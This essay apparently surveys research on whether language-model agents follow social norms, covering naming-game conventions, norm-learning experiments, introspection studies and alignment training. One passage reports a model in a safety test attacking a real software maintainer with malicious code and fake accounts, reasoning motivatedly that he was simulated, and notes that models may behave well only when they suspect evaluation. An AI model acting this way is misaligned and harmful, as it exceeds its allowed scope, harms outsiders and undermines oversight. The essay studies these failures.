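Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, grants models a part in linguistic practice but not full membership. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Eiffel Tower and says that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and tells her about Paris, Texas. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track norms and adjust to them through learned patterns. For norm-responsibility, an agent must also see that norms bind it, treat its commitments as its own and answer for its breaches. In Leighton's view, models have norm-sensitivity and entirely lack norm-responsibility:

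1. A norm-responsible agent recognises its earlier statements as its own and accepts that it has to defend, revise or withdraw them.
2. A model that has said Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept the correction to Canberra, but may make the same mistake in its next conversation.
3. Letting a model write out its reasoning, or store memories between conversations, gives it more text to work from but doesn't make it treat any of that text as binding.
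4. So models are not norm-responsible.

The missing capacity is self-consciousness, in a sense close to Rousse's. Leighton says the argument concerns current designs, but also that better training will not supply this capacity, because the distinction between the two capacities is conceptual. That doesn't follow, because a conceptual distinction doesn't prevent a system from acquiring a capacity it lacks, just as the conceptual distinction between bachelors and husbands doesn't prevent a bachelor from becoming a husband.

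Forgetting a correction is also poor evidence against responsibility. A man with severe amnesia may give the same wrong answer every morning, but each time someone corrects him, he can recognise the mistake as his own and take the answer back. A commitment can still guide him until he forgets it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set a higher standard for full autonomy, requiring an agent to be able to examine and revise its basic values. They argue that current AI systems can't do this, and compare them to people raised under strongly oppressive socialisation, with values that others imposed on them. But such people can still make and break promises, so the comparison suggests that a system could be bound by ordinary norms without being autonomous in this sense. Formosa and colleagues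 also leave open the possibility that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

Leighton's third premise is harder to defend when agents work on lasting tasks. Suppose an agent spends a week rebuilding the post office's parcel-tracking system. On Monday it tells the manager that old tracking numbers will keep working, and records this in its notes. On Thursday it reads the notes, sees that its new design would make the old numbers useless, and either changes the design or tells the manager that it can't do what it said. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists answerability, responsibility for a task and keeping appropriate logs among the norms of accountability, and the agent's conduct fits all of them. It also fits what Leighton requires before written reasoning could support norm-responsibility, because the agent identifies an earlier statement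 as its own, lets it constrain later work and deals with the conflict.

Leighton answers that retrieving a statement does not make it the agent's own. The notes change which tokens are probable, but the agent feels no "distinctive pressure" to resolve an inconsistency as its own. If this pressure is a feeling, Leighton is requiring experience, which an agent doesn't seem to need in order to correct its own mistakes. If it is a standing tendency to find and resolve conflicts among one's own commitments, an agent could have more or less of it, and researchers could test for it.

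One test would be to add another agent's promise to the notes, clearly labelled as the other agent's. An agent that only made its work consistent with whatever text it found would treat that promise like its own. An agent that distinguished its own commitments might tell the manager about the other agent's promise, but would apologise only for breaking its own.

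## How language-model agents behave under social norms

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, study norms among language models in the way that Westra and Andrews propose for animals, defining norms by behaviour and leaving open what produces them. On their definition, a norm is a regularity that the members of a community maintain by rewarding or penalising one another, and that could have turned out differently. They propose three tests:

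1. Does behaviour within the group become more alike?
2. If the members lose their means of rewarding and penalising one another, does the pattern disappear? A pattern that survives can still count if they maintained it earlier.
3. If researchers run the group many times from similar starting points, does it sometimes settle on a different pattern?

The first two tests pick out what Andrews and her co-authors call a normative regularity. The third excludes patterns that competition forces on everyone. Trading firms, for example, race to send signals between Chicago and New York. A special cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm penalises slower rivals by taking their profits, but this competition can only make signals faster. By contrast, the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020 learned to keep prices high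 in a simulated market and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, and the price they settled on varied across 1,000 runs.

The pricing programs therefore seem to have a norm under this definition, which shows how little mental capacity the definition requires. Like the hospital robots that came to keep right, they learned from rewards, and they presumably learned only that undercutting had lowered their rewards, not that it was wrong. This doesn't count against the definition, since Anagnou and Salge want to detect norms first and investigate the mechanism afterwards. But a group of language models could pass all three tests even if none of its members had any sense that something was required of them.

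Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to two published experiments. In the first, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a transcript in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer. Anagnou and Salge don't count this as a norm, because the other participants are lines of text that cannot react to the model. They think the model learned to conform from text written by people who had reasons to fit in. Later training to follow instructions sharply reduced conformity in two families of models, which supports that explanation. But the models also conformed more when they were uncertain, so they may partly have treated the other answers as evidence, as a vervet monkey may when it copies what its new group eats.

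### Conventions among models

The second experiment does pass the tests. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had language models play a naming game. Each round pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks a name from a list of ten. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees its last five rounds and an instruction to collect as many points as it can, but it is not told that it belongs to a population. The population still settles on one name, which can differ between runs.

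Self-interest is enough to explain how agents settle on a convention, like driving on the right. Suppose an agent gains 100 points for matching its partner's choice and loses 50 for failing to match, and four of its last five partners chose M while one chose F. If it predicts that the next partner will follow the same pattern, choosing M will earn it 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 points on average, and choosing F will lose it 20. An agent that only maximizes its points will choose M. To keep to the convention, it has to register what its partners did, which is at most evidence of intentionality.

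The agents show little sign of holding one another to the convention. Under the prompt, players whose names differ "will both be PUNISHED", so the agent that followed the convention loses as much as the one that broke it. To look for more evidence, researchers could stop awarding points once a name was established, then introduce an agent that used a different one. If the others corrected it with nothing to gain, as the three-year-olds corrected Max, they might be treating its choice as a mistake, or they might be imitating written examples of people correcting one another.

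Some of these conventions could hardly have turned out differently. When Ashery and colleagues gave agents only two names to choose from, the agents settled on M over Q and on Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair, but on F over J in only 24. The choice between F and J passes the third test, and the other two apparently fail it. Flint and colleagues (2026), whose results Anagnou and Salge report, found that the outcome also becomes more predictable as populations grow. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones. On this definition, a convention can therefore stop being a norm because the group has grown, even if each agent chooses as before, so the definition is not a good guide to the agents' abilities.

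Games in which agents give something up by conforming are closer to social norms. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025), twelve copies of a model decided how many units to give one another over twelve rounds. The more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. But the agents had instructions to end with as many units as possible, and only high scorers passed on advice, so giving could spread without any agent thinking that it ought to give.

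Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) found that agents could also come to punish others for failing to punish cheats. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating. They may have been enforcing an unusual group norm, or retaliating as the prompt suggested.

### Learning a community's rules

An agent that joins an established group has to work out which of the group's habits are compulsory. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this by having a newcomer discuss difficult exam questions with two other agents who followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a smiley face in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the other two replied only "No response." If it complied, they shared their answers and reasoning,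 which helped the newcomer answer correctly. The researchers chose 48 such rules that the models were unlikely to know from training.

A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. They then added a component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's accordingly. With this component, the newcomer complied about 61 per cent of the time with rules that required adding a symbol or phrase, but only 17 per cent of the time with rules that required an exact count. When the rule required messages to begin with a made-up word, one version complied 62 per cent of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2 per cent of the time for "zorbax". A system that had grasped the rule "begin with this word" should not find one nonsense word so much harder than another.

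The researchers next gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits too, and those that followed the real rule best generally copied them the most. In one case the rule required only a certain symbol, but the component inferred that a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" were also required.

Copying everything makes sense for someone who doesn't know which habits matter, such as a traveller at a formal dinner, but it makes less sense when copying has a drawback. To create one, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that wasted words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the newcomers apparently kept copying and ran out of space. With the strongest model tried in the editing component, both correct answers and compliance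 fell by more than half.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without distinguishing which behaviour a community enforces. This is the most likely explanation, although the word limit may also have worsened the results. The newcomer was also a small model, and a larger one might do better. The result bears mainly on social recognition, because a newcomer has to distinguish what the group demands from what its members happen to do. The hospital robots could not do this either.

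### Stating a norm and acting on it

Models do much better when asked about familiar norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories about knocking on doors, littering, punctuality, offering a seat to the elderly and waiting one's turn in line. The models had to identify the norm, judge whether anyone had broken it, and notice whether a bystander had scolded the offender or punished others for staying silent. The two best, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, were right more than 96 per cent of the time, but did worse when the stories were comic strips.

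These answers are some evidence that a model can represent a rule and a breach of it. But people have written a great deal about queue-jumping, and GPT-4o wrote the stories itself, so a model could do well by repeating familiar judgements. Good answers also don't show that a model would keep its place in a line. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise for a breach and promise to change without changing its behaviour, and they recommend measuring actions instead of words.

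In a safety test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

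Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, it resembles that of the visitor to the post office who took people sheltering from the rain for a queue. To test whether it was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools. The model was to continue from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer. When asked, with about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to carry on with all 16, it still attacked in every sample.

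The investigators also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which they reasonably find worrying. The explicit ban usually changed what the model did, but facts from which it could have worked out the ban did not. The model failed to apply a more general norm, against harming outsiders, to a situation that it could describe correctly when asked.

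Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators identified supported the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, but they had only indirect evidence about the training.

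People also reason like this. A man in a hurry may persuade himself that the queue is for a different counter, but the rule still binds him. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is evidence that the norm didn't guide it on these occasions, and that its correct answers about the norm were a poor predictor of whether it would. Norms could still bind it, as the queue rule binds the man.

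Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises with similar opportunities. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
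| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 cited the norm, while GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected obstacles. GPT-5.5's conduct therefore only conformed to the norm, like that of the woman who stops by the radiator. If written reasoning fairly reflects what a model is doing, which the investigators could not confirm, only Opus 5.5 shows signs of being guided by the norm.

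However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have held back because attacking was wrong, or because somebody seemed to be checking. In the second case they would resemble Holmes's bad man, who obeys the law only to avoid punishment. GPT-6 Astra's score is also difficult to interpret, because the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

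### Training on conduct and training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on discussion of ethics improved a model's conduct more than training on examples of good conduct, although a model may be able to state a norm without acting on it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. They then compared several kinds of further training, measuring the amount of each in tokens of text.

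| Further training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About as much text, in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice, a user described a problem of their own, and the assistant explained what it thought they should do. None of these situations resembled the test dilemmas, yet the model trained on the advice did as well in the dilemmas as one trained on 28 times as much text that did resemble them, and it behaved better in a broader set of tests. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour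 rose to 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar dilemma the model tends to continue the prompt as if it were a dramatic story, drawing on what it has read about how AI characters behave. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Alternatively, the model may have learned norms by applying them to other people and then applied them to itself. That would be an important ability, as the case of the shopper with the torn sack of sugar shows, but this evidence supports the simpler explanation.

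On this explanation, training changes which character the model portrays. Norms could still guide the model, because a person's character also affects which norms she acts on. But someone who regards blackmail as forbidden should not find it less forbidden under another name. The results also don't show that the model examines its motives, as Korsgaard requires. The reasons in the training text were explanations for a user. A model could learn to give them, and to act like someone who gives them, without asking itself whether to follow an inclination. It is also unclear how well such training carries over to other situations. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to align Mythos 5 may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

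### Detecting states placed in a model

A model's statements about its own thoughts are weak evidence of self-consciousness, because the model may be imitating the many similar statements people have written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore tested whether a model could detect a change made to its internal activity. Working at Anthropic, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model's network. In a later conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activity while it answered.

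Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, even under the most favourable settings. It had to report the injection before using the word, so it could not have inferred the injected thought from its own answer. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials with nothing injected, and injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Its success depended on being given the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

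Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what norm-following requires. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as though Opus 4.1 had just said it. The model then disowned the word as an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. So the model apparently uses traces of its earlier states to decide whether a statement was its own. This bears on Leighton's claim that models do not recognise their statements as theirs, and it resembles the test of adding another agent's promise to an agent's notes. Being fooled by an injection doesn't disqualify the model, since magnetic stimulation can also convince people that they chose a movement.

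Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that models may detect only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's first experiment, the model's state was unusual in exactly the trials with an injection, so the results cannot show whether it detected the injection or only the unusual state. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run these trials on Lindsey's model.

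Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate detection would not be enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. The message would be accurate, but the program would not represent the altered state as its own, any more than a thermostat does when it registers the cold. Singh and colleagues require the model to have a representation of another of its own representations. Lindsey accepts a similar condition and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that it is met.

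Later experiments disagree about how much models can report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected concepts into Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, and the model could still detect them afterwards. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separated noticing an injection from identifying it. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but the control conditions did not explain all of the detection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports the view that models process information about their internal states before they report them.

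Other results are negative. In one comparison in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), two models did no better than chance. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers induced a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and that they could read from its activity. The model could be trained to name the state, but without that training it hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore affect a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it, as an implicit bias can in a person.

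Accurate reports can have shallow causes, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a different criterion, that the same internal process should produce both a decision and the report about it. This would help evaluate the reasons in the table of attacks. If the process that made Opus 5.5 hold back also produced its statement that the attack was out of scope, we would have better grounds for thinking that the norm guided the model.

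None of these experiments tests reflective self-consciousness in Korsgaard's sense. A model can detect the concept "dust" without judging whether the thought is a good reason for anything, and without resolving a conflict among its commitments, which Rousse's criteria require. The experiments may also demand more than norm-following does. A woman who rejoins a queue in the wrong place can notice her mistake from where she is standing, without knowing what is happening in her brain. The experiment with "bread" is more relevant than the injected thoughts to the weaker requirement that a system notice its own violations. An experiment in which the misplaced statement broke a rule would be more relevant still.

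### Roles and settings

Bito and colleagues (2026), whose study Anagnou and Salge discuss, tested whether models respond to their social surroundings. Each model attended a simulated meeting, heard its peers argue for one option and voted on a question that had no correct answer. Five of the six models sided with their peers more often when the ballot carried their names, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when the peers were colleagues they would keep working with.

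The models' votes depended on who would see them and what might follow, which seems to require some representation of the setting. But one would expect the same behaviour from a system trained on text about office politics. It would also fit a system that sought a good review without regard for the group's norms. There was no actual review or future meeting, so the models either took the description at face value or continued it the way people in such stories usually behave.

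The effect of the name Claude is also a sort of sensitivity to roles, though an unwelcome one. The models were more inclined to behave well in a role that their training had covered. But neither experiment keeps a role the same while changing who fills it, as happened when a second official replaced the injured referee.

Gürcan and Challenger propose that researchers build shared collections of artificial personas that differ in only one feature, such as a role, a relationship or a commitment, which could make such tests systematic. For example, a researcher could give an agent the role of a clerk who may refund a parcel only with the manager's approval, and then replace the manager halfway through the day.

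Passing this test would not be enough, because a bank's payment software can do the same. It would be more telling if the new manager approved her own refund, which the written rule did not forbid, and the agent questioned it because managers should not decide their own claims. Even then, the agent might be repeating a principle common in its training text. Researchers could check by inventing an office with unfamiliar roles, whose duties the agent had to learn by watching who objected to what. Some current agents would find that difficult, judging by the newcomers that copied "velmish".
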